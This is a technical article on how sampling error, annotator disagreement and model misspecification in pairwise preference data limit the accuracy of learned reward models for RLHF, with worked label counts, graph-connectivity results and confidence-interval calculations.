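# Sampling Error in Preference Data and the Reliability of Learned Reward Models

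## How comparisons become a reward signal, and where chance enters

A language model is a program that continues text. After its first training on a very large body of writing, it can answer the same request in many ways, some useful and some wrong or harmful. Its developers want to make the good answers more likely, but nobody has a formula for a good answer. People can, however, compare two answers and pick the one they prefer, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the family of methods that turns these judgements into a numerical reward and then trains the language model to produce answers that receive higher rewards.

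A preference dataset is always finite, and it could have contained different requests, different answers, or judgments from different people or from the same people on a different day. The learned reward therefore contains some error due to chance alone, called sampling error. This error matters more here than in an opinion poll because a language model is then trained to maximise the estimated reward, and it tends to drift towards answers that the estimate overrates, whatever the reason for the overrating.

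### From prompts to a policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of the pipeline that much later work starts from. To build InstructGPT, a precursor of ChatGPT, the team at OpenAI first fine-tuned an existing model, GPT-3, on answers written by contractors. Contractors from a team of about 40 then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts (the texts that users submit). A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give six comparisons and nine give 36. Each comparison is a preference label, which records which of two responses to a prompt ranked higher.

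The team fitted a reward model to these labels. This was a second language model with a new final layer that returned a single number for a prompt and a response. In the last step, the original language model became the policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule for producing responses. The policy generated a response, the reward model scored it, and a training algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The prompts in this step had no human labels because the reward model's scores replaced the contractors' judgments.

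Ouyang and colleagues also penalised the policy for moving far from its starting point, the reference policy. For a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is the KL divergence. To compute it, draw responses from the policy, take the logarithm of how many times likelier each one is under the policy than under the reference policy, and average. The result is zero when the two agree, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy seldom produces. The reward model learned from responses much like the reference policy's, so its scores deserve less trust as the divergence grows.

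Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest score. With n = 1 nothing changes, and a larger n increases both the learned reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy. Researchers often calculate this divergence as log n − (n−1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.6 for n = 100. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, where the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true divergence when every response is very improbable and n is modest.

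*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip the separate reward model. Its method, DPO, defines the reward of a response as β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. Training adjusts the policy directly until this implied reward fits the same preference labels under the same model of choice, so chance errors in the labels affect a DPO policy too.

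Frontier developers still use human comparisons, but no longer on their own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its paid crowd workers. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* says that when the company trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment training was standard RLHF data from chats. The company has since added documents built around its constitution for the model and a wider range of training environments. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that how developers balance human labels against labels from other AI systems in the latest models is not public.

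Lambert also describes what a label leaves out. Annotators often mark their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and developers then commonly reduce the mark to a binary choice before fitting. The label records only that one response was judged better than the other, and both may be wrong.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Getting from labels to scores takes an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden reward $r$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

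$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The function σ is the logistic function. When the rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. That chance rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Conversely, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that A is preferred. If 60% of raters prefer A, the gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

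Fitting means finding the rewards under which the observed labels are most probable, the maximum-likelihood estimate. With $y_i^+$ for the preferred response in the i-th of N comparisons and $y_i^-$ for the other, this amounts to minimising

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x_i,y_i^+)-\hat r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

Anyone who has met logistic regression will recognise the expression. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, make the link explicit with a linear reward. Suppose the language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers φ(x, y), its features; the list has 768 entries in the smallest version of GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3. Let the reward be a weighted sum of them, η·φ(x, y). Then the log-odds of preferring A are

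$$\eta\cdot\big[\phi(x,A)-\phi(x,B)\big],$$

and estimating the weights η is an ordinary logistic regression in which each data point is the difference between two responses. (It has no intercept, because swapping A and B must swap the probabilities.) In practice developers usually train the whole network along with the weights, which makes the regression nonlinear but leaves the loss as it was.

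This loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of the two responses in a pair, so the labels can teach only differences, and adding 10 to every reward leaves each predicted probability unchanged. The shift can also vary from prompt to prompt, as Rafailov and colleagues note, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. An answer about cooking that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer about tax law that scores 1. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by hand, and chose it so that the contractors' written demonstrations scored 0 on average. The shift does no harm in training, because two rewards that differ by a constant for each prompt have the same optimal policy under the penalised objective above. But a raw score does not measure absolute quality, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its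 accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to.

Even a difference in scores is learnable only where comparisons connect the two responses. The comparisons form a graph in which each response is a point and each comparison is a line between two points. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) defines what the data can determine relative to this graph. If no line joins two clusters of points, all the scores in one cluster can shift by the same amount without changing the fit. For a fixed list of items, *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the condition for a finite estimate, unique up to a constant: every item must be reachable from every other by following lines from winner to loser. Language models seldom see the same response twice, so the connections have to come from features. A label about one apology letter informs the score of another if the two share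 features. If the comparisons never contrast a feature, its effect on the score is a guess based on the network's earlier training.

### One pair, five labels

Take a single pair for which 60% of raters prefer A, and ask one rater at random. The label points the wrong way 40% of the time. Asking five independent raters and going with the majority helps less than one might expect: three or more of the five will favour B with probability

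$$\binom{5}{3}(0.4)^3(0.6)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.4)^4(0.6)+(0.4)^5\approx 0.317,$$

so the majority is still wrong about 32% of the time. With 25 raters the figure is 15%, and with 101 it is about 2%.

The size of the reward gap is harder to pin down than its sign. The true gap is 0.41, and a fit to these five labels alone can return only one of six values:

| Labels for A, out of five | How often this happens | Fitted reward gap |
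|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | no finite value (A infinitely better) |
| 4 | 25.9% | +1.39 |
| 3 | 34.6% | +0.41 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −0.41 |
| 1 | 7.7% | −1.39 |
| 0 | 1.0% | no finite value (B infinitely better) |

The fit is right about a third of the time, greatly overstates A's advantage over B another third, and ranks B above A the rest. The error shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of labels. At 100 labels, the standard error of the gap is about 0.2, which is still half the gap, and reducing it to a tenth of the gap takes roughly 2,500 labels.

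In practice, nobody collects 2,500 labels for one pair. Most comparisons in the InstructGPT data had a single label because of cost, and a reward gap estimated from one label alone is always infinite, either positive or negative. Reward models work because they pool labels across pairs. If thousands of pairs differ in whether the response answers the question asked, all their labels bear on the same weights, and the 40% that point the wrong way largely cancel out. A feature that appears in only twenty pairs has too few labels for the errors to cancel reliably. The total size of a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how well it determines any particular part of the reward.

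### What the dataset is a sample of

The coin flip in that example is the last of several draws. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) formalize the standard procedure in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. A prompt comes from a fixed distribution, the responses come from a distribution that depends on the prompt, and the label comes from a Bernoulli distribution (a weighted coin) whose weight the Bradley–Terry formula sets. In real data collection, the last step involves two draws, first of an annotator and then of the answer that annotator gives on a particular day, which can depend on how tired they are.

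These draws call for different remedies. Sending the same pair to more people averages out the effects of which annotator was chosen and their mood that day, but it doesn't correct an unlucky selection of prompts. Adding new prompts helps with the selection, but if the same few people label them, their peculiarities stay in the data. InstructGPT, for example, had six or more comparisons for each of 33,000 prompts, which makes at least about 200,000 labels, all from about 40 people.

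When labels share a draw, their effective sample size, meaning the number of independent labels that would carry as much information, is also smaller than the number of labels collected. For example, one person's ranking of nine responses yields thirty-six comparisons, but they all reflect that person's opinion of the same nine texts. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit, because comparisons from the same ranking were so strongly correlated. Keeping each ranking together as one training item prevented the overfitting.

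### Error that more labels leave in place

Collecting more independent data reduces sampling error but not bias. Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The first hundred labels will give weak evidence of this preference and the first million will leave no doubt about it, but the reward model will reward length in either case. Lambert lists verbosity among the known biases of preference data, along with a tendency for the opening words of a response to determine which response is preferred.

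Whether an error counts as bias depends on what is being estimated. The prompts for InstructGPT came mostly from customers of OpenAI's early API, most of them admitted from a waitlist. That list began with OpenAI employees, which skewed the eventual group towards the company's own networks. If the goal is to learn what gets rewarded on these customers' prompts, chance variation in which prompts arrived is sampling error. Selection through the waitlist becomes a bias when the goal is to learn what people in general want, and collecting ten times as many prompts from the same customers would not reduce it.

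A wrong model of choice can also cause lasting error, even when every rater is careful and every group is represented in proportion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model: preferences are transitive, one number captures the quality of a response, only the difference between two responses' numbers affects the choice, and annotators have no effects of their own. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions. For example, if 60% of raters prefer response A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the model implies that 69% prefer A to C. If the real share is 50%, perhaps because A and C differ on some quality that B hides, no set of rewards reproduces all three percentages. With equally many labels on each pair, the best fit predicts 53%, 53% and 57%, and collecting more labels leaves those predictions roughly unchanged.

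Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out in general what such a fit converges to. If some set of rewards matches the true choice probabilities, and the reward model is flexible enough to express it, the fit recovers those probabilities with unlimited data, but only for the pairs that occur in the data. Otherwise the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the truth in average KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it is compared. Because of this weighting, two teams that sample the same population but compare different pairs will end up with different rewards, and neither team's error will be sampling error.

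Worse, the labels may not be enough to determine which of several explanations is right. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters whose log-odds for i over j equal $\beta_{ij}(v_i-v_j)+\eta_{ij}$. Here $v$ is the reward they would act on after deliberating, β measures how much attention they pay, and η is a default that favours one option regardless of reward. For any proposed rewards, some set of defaults fits the choice probabilities perfectly. With β = 1, the 60% preference for A could reflect a true gap of 0.41 and no default, or a gap of −1 and a default of 1.41 in A's favour. More labels of the same kind would measure the 60% more precisely but would not distinguish between these explanations. Distinguishing them requires outside restrictions or a different kind of data.

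Disagreement among raters needs separate treatment, because people easily confuse it with uncertainty. Write Y for the label on a pair X, equal to 1 if A wins, and θ for the unknown parameters of the reward model. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty estimates in reward models, splits the variance of the next label in the standard way:

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y\mid X]=\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X;\theta]\big)+\mathbb{E}_\theta\big(\mathrm{Var}[Y\mid X;\theta]\big).$$

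The first term is uncertainty about the true preference rate, and it goes to zero with enough data. The second is the variance the label would still have if the rate were known. For a 60/40 pair it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, however much data is collected. The Bradley–Terry model attributes this variance entirely to the label and treats the reward as fixed, so more data can remove any remaining uncertainty about the reward.

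The 60% in this calculation could arise in two ways. Every rater might choose A 60% of the time, or 60% of raters might always choose A and the rest always choose B. One label from each of many raters cannot distinguish these cases, but repeated labels from the same raters can. The distinction affects how much information a given labeling budget yields. In the second case, the majority of five labels from one randomly chosen rater wrongly favors B 40% of the time, no better than a single label. The distinction also affects how to interpret a reward gap of 0.41, which is a fair summary of the first case but a poor one of the second. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated human annotations often fall into clusters or opposite poles instead of scattering around a mean. Liu and colleagues conclude that the hard part is deciding, before any estimation, whether the target is an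 average preference, a separate one for each group or person, or some compromise between them.

### Two questions for the evidence

Suppose the target is settled and the model of choice is roughly right. Two things then need measuring: how wrong is the learned reward, and how much does that harm the policy? Zhu and colleagues keep these apart. They measure the first as the distance between the estimated and the true reward parameters, which concentration bounds (guarantees that an estimate lies within a stated distance of the truth) can limit. For the second they take a policy $\hat\pi$ that always picks the response with the highest learned reward and compute the true reward it gives up,

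$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[r^*(x,\pi^*(x))-r^*(x,\hat\pi(x))\big],$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward and $\pi^*$ the policy that is best under it.

A large error in a reward model's scores can be harmless. If the model rates a terrible response as even worse than it is, a policy will avoid that response either way. A small error can do harm because the policy favors responses with high scores. If 16 responses are equally good and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score will overstate its response's quality by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, and best-of-16 selects that response. Reinforcement learning searches far more widely than 16 draws and can reach responses unlike any in the labelled pairs, and the reward model's scores for those responses may contain larger errors. Accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore helps measure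 the reward model's error but is weak evidence of how much harm that error will do once a policy is optimized against it.

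## What theory says about the error in the learned reward

The error in a learned reward depends on how many labels there are, which pairs they cover, and how many parameters must be estimated. The arithmetic is simplest for one pair of responses with many independent labels. The analysis of larger problems also uses two results from that case: how much a preference rate varies between samples, and how the logistic function relates that rate to a reward gap.

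### One pair with many labels

Suppose a fraction $p$ of raters would prefer A to B, and $n$ independent raters give one label each. Let $\hat p$ be the fraction of labels that favour A. Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963, limits the chance that $\hat p$ lands far from $p$:

$$P\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The inequality holds for every $n$ and every $p$. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives $n=\log(40)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that is 184.4, so 185 labels are enough to estimate the preference rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Getting within 5 points takes 738 labels, and within 1 point about 18,400. These counts are conservative, since the usual normal approximation gives about 96 labels for 10 points even when the pair is evenly split, which is the hardest case.

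This guarantee covers one pair. To cover 10,000 pairs at once, each pair can have only a ten-thousandth of the 5% chance of failure, which raises the requirement to 645 labels per pair. The increase is modest because the number of labels depends on the logarithm of the failure probability, but the total is still 6.45 million labels.

The reward gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and it's harder to estimate than the rate. The slope of this function is $1/(p(1-p))$, and the standard error of $\hat p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Multiplying the two gives the standard error of the estimated gap,

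$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}},$$

which grows as raters approach unanimity:

| Raters who prefer A | True reward gap | Standard error with 185 labels | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.15 | 400 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.15 | 417 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.25 | 1,111 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.74 | 10,101 |

In the last row, 185 labels contain about two dissenting votes on average. One dissent gives an estimated gap of 5.2, and three give 4.1. About 16% of the time nobody dissents, and the estimate is infinite. So when labelers nearly all agree on a pair, a few labels are usually enough to tell which response is better, but even 185 give a very poor estimate of the size of the gap.

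Whether the size of the error matters depends on how the learned reward is used. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. That is enough for best-of-n, which picks the same response under any increasing transformation of the scores, but not for training with a KL penalty, where the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. With β = 1, overstating the reward gap between two responses by 1 makes the favoured response 2.7 times as likely, relative to the other, as it should be.

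### Many responses linked by comparisons

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, analyzed the error in the learned rewards when $d$ items each have their own unknown reward and $n$ comparisons are spread over a set of pairs fixed in advance. They found that the error depends on the shape of the comparison graph.

Let $e_1,\dots,e_d$ be the errors in the estimated rewards, shifted so that they sum to zero. A comparison of items a and b can reveal only the difference $e_a-e_b$. Now take the average of $(e_a-e_b)^2$ over all the comparisons, and let $\lambda_2$ be the smallest value this average can have when the squared errors themselves sum to 1. If $\lambda_2$ is tiny, some pattern of large errors barely shows up in any compared pair, so the labels can do little to correct it. Shah and colleagues proved that the maximum-likelihood estimate satisfies

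$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(\hat r_j-r_j)^2\;\le\; c\,\frac{d}{\lambda_2\,n},$$

where $c$ depends on the range of the rewards. They also proved that no method, on any graph, can push the worst-case total below a constant times $d^2/n$. Some graphs reach that limit. One is the complete graph, which compares every pair. Another is the star, which compares everything with one central item. Expanders also reach it; these are sparse graphs in which no large group of items is poorly connected to the rest. A chain, a ring or a barbell (two dense clusters with a single link) has an error of at least order $d^3/n$.

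A calculation shows where the extra factor of $d$ comes from. Connecting 1,000 items of similar quality in a star or a chain takes 999 links, so 100,000 comparisons give each link about 100 labels, and each link's estimated gap has a standard error of 0.2. On the star, any two outer items are two links apart, so their estimated gap has a standard error of 0.28. On the chain, the estimated gap between the two ends is the sum of 999 estimated gaps, and its standard error is 6.3, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

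The barbell could more plausibly arise by accident, when a team merges two datasets that barely overlap. With 500 items in each cluster and ten million comparisons spread evenly over all the links, the single bridge between the clusters gets 40 labels. Every estimated reward difference between the clusters then includes the same bridge error, which has a standard error of 0.32, however precisely the team knows the rewards within each cluster.

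The squared error in the reward gap, averaged over the compared pairs, is of order $d/n$ for every connected graph. This average leaves out pairs that were never compared, so a learned reward can predict new labels well on the pairs it was trained on and still be badly wrong about two items at opposite ends of a chain of comparisons.

The constants in these results seem to be modest. In simulations by Shah and colleagues with star graphs and complete graphs, the total error was between 0 and 9 times $d^2/n$. The results require a limit on how large rewards can be. Without one, the worst-case error is infinite, for the same reason that unanimous labels give an infinite gap. Asking people for numerical scores instead of comparisons would change the constant but not the rate.

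None of this applies directly to a language model's responses, because the comparisons are far too sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with a public chatbot leaderboard that also used the Bradley–Terry model. The leaderboard had 1.7 million votes on 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. A typical preference dataset has about N/2 comparisons for N responses, since each response appears once, so the comparison graph consists of disconnected pairs. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

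### Rewards as weighted sums of features

Features supply the missing connections. If the reward is a weighted sum $\eta\cdot\phi(x,y)$ of $d$ known features, what matters is how many features there are, not how many responses. For this case Zhu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the maximum-likelihood weights $\hat\eta$ satisfy

$$\|\hat\eta-\eta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\,n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

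The symbols mean the following:

- $\eta^*$ is the vector of true weights, $n$ the number of comparisons, and $C$ a constant that is the same for every problem but whose value the proof leaves open.
- $\Sigma$ describes which feature differences the data contain. With $z_i$ for the difference between the two responses' features in comparison i, it is the average of $z_iz_i^\top$.
- $\|v\|_\Sigma$ is $\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}$. With λ = 0, the left-hand side works out as the root-mean-square error in the reward gap over the labelled pairs.
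- $B$ is the greatest length allowed for the weight vector. With $L$ as the greatest length of a feature vector, every reward lies between −LB and LB.
- $\lambda$ is a small positive number that makes the distance count errors in every direction, including those the data never contrast ($I$ is the identity matrix). In those directions the bound is no better than the assumed limit B.
- $\gamma$ is the smallest value that $p(1-p)$ can take for any pair, given the range of the rewards.

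The proof bounds the error in the fitted weights using the slope and curvature of the training loss. At the true weights, the slope would be zero with infinitely many labels, but with $n$ labels it is off by about $\sqrt{d/n}$ because each of the $d$ directions adds its own noise. The loss also curves upward around the true weights. Each comparison contributes curvature in proportion to its $p(1-p)$, so the total is at least γ times Σ. Since the fitted weights minimize the loss, their distance from the true weights is at most the slope divided by the curvature, which is of order $\sqrt{d/n}/\gamma$. Halving this error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features doubles the comparisons needed for the same error.

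The factor γ can greatly increase the number of comparisons required, because it shrinks exponentially as the range of rewards grows. When the largest possible gap between rewards is big, increasing it by 1 multiplies the required number of comparisons by about $e^2$, or 7.4.

No method can avoid the $\sqrt{d/n}$ dependence without further assumptions. Zhu and colleagues note that the lower bound Shah and colleagues proved for separate items also applies here, and it depends on $d$ and $n$ in the same way as the upper bound. But the two bounds depend differently on the range of the rewards. In the results of Shah and colleagues, a wider range raises the upper bound and lowers the lower one, so the exponential factor may be due more to the method of proof than to the problem.

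Zhu and colleagues also give a bound for rankings of K responses split into pairs, as in InstructGPT. In that bound, $n$ is the number of rankings, not pairs. When data are plentiful, fitting the probability of the whole ranking is more efficient than splitting it, and in their simulations the advantage was larger for rankings of nine responses than of four.

### From the formula to a number of comparisons

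The survey by Liu and colleagues gives the number of features as 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B, two small open models. Suppose rewards have LB = 2, and the aim is a typical error of 0.1 in the reward gap, which near an even split is 2.5 percentage points of preference rate. Take δ = 0.05, set the unknown constant C to 1 and ignore the λ term. The lemma as printed has $\gamma=1/(2+e^{-LB}+e^{LB})$, which is 0.105, and the number of comparisons is

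$$n=\frac{4096+\log 20}{0.105^2\times 0.1^2}\approx 37\text{ million}.$$

Even 37 million is too low for the stated assumptions. Two rewards between −2 and 2 can differ by 4, and the paper's proof has $e^{2LB}$ where the lemma has $e^{LB}$. With the proof's version, γ is 0.018 and the figure rises to about 1.3 billion. The figure of 37 million is right if two rewards can't differ by more than 2, which means that no response beats another more than 88% of the time.

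Public datasets fall far short of both numbers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) uses 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, which collected feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The InstructGPT data had at least 200,000 comparisons, derived from rankings. Yet reward models fitted to datasets of this size are useful, so the calculation must be too pessimistic.

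This is partly because the bound covers the worst case. It treats every comparison as if it were as lopsided as the assumptions allow, and it must hold for every possible set of true weights.

Another part is that the data probably don't use all 4,096 dimensions. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie close to a much lower-dimensional surface. This would help because $d$ enters the proof as an upper bound on a sum over directions, and a direction with hardly any variation adds almost nothing to that sum. If only 100 directions mattered, the 37 million would fall to about 930,000.

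Pretraining is presumably why so few directions would matter. A language model trained on a great deal of text already represents whether an answer is on topic, polite or fluent, so the labels are needed only to estimate how much people care about each. The bound accounts for pretraining only by assuming that the right features exist.

The target of 0.1 is also stricter than many uses require. An error below 1 still puts two responses with a true gap of 1 in the right order. Raising the target to a typical error of 0.5 divides every number above by 25.

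The bound is therefore a good guide to how the error changes, though not to how large a dataset should be. It also indicates where the error could be largest. For two responses whose features differ by $v$, the error in their reward gap is at most the bound times $\sqrt{v^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}v}$. If one feature's variance in the labelled pairs is a hundredth of another's, the guarantee is about ten times weaker for a gap that depends on the first feature. Anyone who has the features can compute the square-root factor for a new pair without collecting new labels. Methods for choosing comparisons and methods for making a policy cautious about poorly sampled responses are both based on this factor.

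### Confidence intervals from Fisher information

A worst-case bound isn't the only way to put a margin of error on a reward. Statisticians more often use Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish the true parameters from nearby ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, one comparison contributes

$$p(1-p)\,zz^\top,$$

as the survey by Liu and colleagues sets out. A comparison is therefore informative when the two responses have very different features but raters are nonetheless split. Let $\hat I$ be the average of this matrix over the dataset. When $n$ is large, the fitted weights are approximately normally distributed around the true ones with covariance $\hat I^{-1}/n$, and a 95% confidence interval for the gap between two responses whose features differ by $v$ is

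$$v\cdot\hat\eta\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{v^\top\hat I^{-1}v}{n}}.$$

With one feature and one pair, the square root reduces to the standard error in the first table.

Fisher information also gives a more realistic count of comparisons. If every pair has the same $p(1-p)$, the mean squared error in the gap over the labelled pairs is about $d/(n\,p(1-p))$. This has only one factor of $p(1-p)$, where the lemma has γ squared. The lemma's proof combines the least curvature that any pair could have with the most noise, but a lopsided pair has little of both. For a typical error of 0.1, with C = 1 in the lemma, the required numbers are:

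| Calculation | 4,096 directions | 100 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma, gaps of up to 4 | 1.3 billion | 33 million |
| Lemma, gaps of up to 2 | 37 million | 930,000 |
| Fisher information, every gap equal to 2 | 3.9 million | 95,000 |
| Fisher information, every gap close to 0 | 1.6 million | 40,000 |

The bottom right-hand figure is about the size of PRISM, which shows that theory and practice need not conflict, although it doesn't prove that preference data have 100 effective dimensions. However, the last two rows are large-sample approximations and provide no guarantee at a particular $n$.

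These calculations treat all annotators as equally reliable, but Liu, Lu and Sun let reliability vary. In their model, an annotator prefers A to B with probability $\sigma\big(s\,[r(A)-r(B)]\big)$, where the reliability $s$ depends on characteristics such as age, education and familiarity with language models. An annotator with $s$ near zero picks almost at random, and one with negative $s$ tends to pick the worse response. The information in a label becomes $s^2p(1-p)\,zz^\top$, so on close pairs, four labels from an annotator with $s=0.5$ are as informative as one from an annotator with $s=1$.

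Having to estimate reliability widens the intervals further. Labels near 50/50 could mean that the responses are about equally good or that the annotators are careless, and the data have to separate the two. Mathematically, the information about the reward weights falls from $I_{\eta\eta}$ to

$$I_{\eta\eta}-I_{\eta s}\,I_{ss}^{-1}\,I_{s\eta},$$

where the subscript $s$ stands for the unknown reliability parameters. Consider a reward with one feature, where half the annotators have a known reliability of 1 and the other half share an unknown one. The second group's labels reveal only the product of their reliability and the weight, so they add nothing to what the first group's labels reveal about the weight itself. The standard error is the same as if half the labels had never been collected, 41% larger than for a full set of labels from annotators with reliability 1. With many features the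 loss is milder, because the second group still reveals how the weights compare with each other and leaves only their overall scale unknown. The PRISM model has 37 reliability parameters and 2,048 reward weights, so estimating reliability can add variance along at most 37 directions.

Liu, Lu and Sun checked their intervals in 2,000 simulated trials with three reward weights and two reliability parameters. Intervals meant to contain the true reward 95% of the time did so in 92% to 94% of trials with 200 comparisons, and in about 95% with 600. They then fitted the model to PRISM and used it to score answers from two open models, Zephyr and Dolly. On a request for a film review, the answers scored 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so neither answer was clearly better under the fitted model. On a request for a Bloody Mary recipe, the scores were 1.445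 and −0.101, and the interval ran from 0.38 to 2.71, which clearly favored Zephyr's answer. But that answer was a recipe for a Bloody Maria, which is made with tequila. The interval measures sampling error in the reward, not whether the reward reflects the right thing. Over 805 prompts, Zephyr won six more than it lost, a win rate of 50.4% with ties counted as half a win.

The PRISM intervals may be inaccurate for two reasons. First, the theory assumes that the number of comparisons grows without limit while the number of parameters stays fixed. The simulations had at least 40 comparisons per parameter, but the PRISM fit had about 16 after the authors set aside a fifth of the data for testing. Second, they computed the variance of the difference between two scores by adding the scores' variances, on the grounds that the answers came from different language models. But both scores use the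 same estimated weights, so their errors are correlated. Two answers to one prompt share many features and will probably be overrated or underrated together, which would make the intervals too wide.

### When the reward model is a neural network

Training the whole network changes the features along with the weights. Zhu and colleagues extended their bound to smooth nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound contains a term that depends on how sharply the reward bends as the parameters change, and this term doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. They left open whether a bound of this type can go to zero.

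Most theory for networks therefore bounds the error in the predictions rather than in the weights. It starts by counting the functions that the network could represent. Suppose a team chooses among N reward models and wants each one's accuracy on the training comparisons to be within 10 points of its accuracy on new ones. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all N at once gives $n=\log(40N)/0.02$, where n is the number of training comparisons. A network with a billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, has $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so the formula gives about 550 billion comparisons. This is useless as a requirement because training starts from a pretrained network and reaches only a tiny fraction of those settings.

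A better count treats two networks as one if their outputs never differ by more than a small tolerance. The number of distinct networks left is the covering number. Sun and colleagues used it to prove what they describe as the first risk bound for Bradley–Terry reward models in language-model alignment. Their reward model is a network that takes a fixed list of $d$ features and returns a score. The logarithm of its covering number grows roughly with the number of nonzero weights times the number of layers. The total error then has three sources: how well the best network of that size can match the true reward, how far training stops short of the best fit, and the sampling error, which is about the log covering number divided by $n$. A larger network reduces the first and increases the last. At the best compromise, and provided training gets close enough to the best fit, the error in the predicted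 preference probabilities (a capped version of KL divergence) falls, apart from logarithmic factors and the number of layers, like

$$n^{-\frac{(1+a)k}{(1+a)k+d}}.$$

Here $k$ measures the smoothness of the true reward, roughly how many times one can differentiate it. The value of $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when near-unanimous pairs are rarer.

The rate slows sharply as the number of features grows, because $d$ is in the denominator of the exponent. With $k=2$ and $a=1$, four features give an exponent of one half, so halving the error takes four times as much data. With ten features it takes 11 times as much, with 100 features 67 million times, and with 4,096 features the factor has more than 300 digits. The theorem establishes that a suitable network converges to the true preference probabilities, but it provides no practical assurance at any real sample size. The earlier bounds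 bring the requirement down to millions by assuming that the reward is linear. A much faster rate may be possible if real rewards depend smoothly on a few combinations of features, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

Lopsided pairs are a problem here too. Sun and colleagues convert an error in probability into an error in reward gap by dividing by a factor of the form $p(1-p)$, which is small when one response is almost always preferred. They conclude that comparisons should be between responses of fairly similar quality.

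### Assumptions that real data break

Every calculation above assumes that the labels are independent given the pairs. When labels from the same annotator are correlated, the formulas give an interval that is too narrow.

They also assume that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. When it isn't, the interval converges on the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward rather than on what people prefer. Its width can also be wrong, because Fisher information measures the spread of the estimate only if the model is correct. Allowing for differences in annotators' reliability removes one source of misfit, but it doesn't help when annotators want different things, because Liu, Lu and Sun still assume that all annotators share the same underlying reward.

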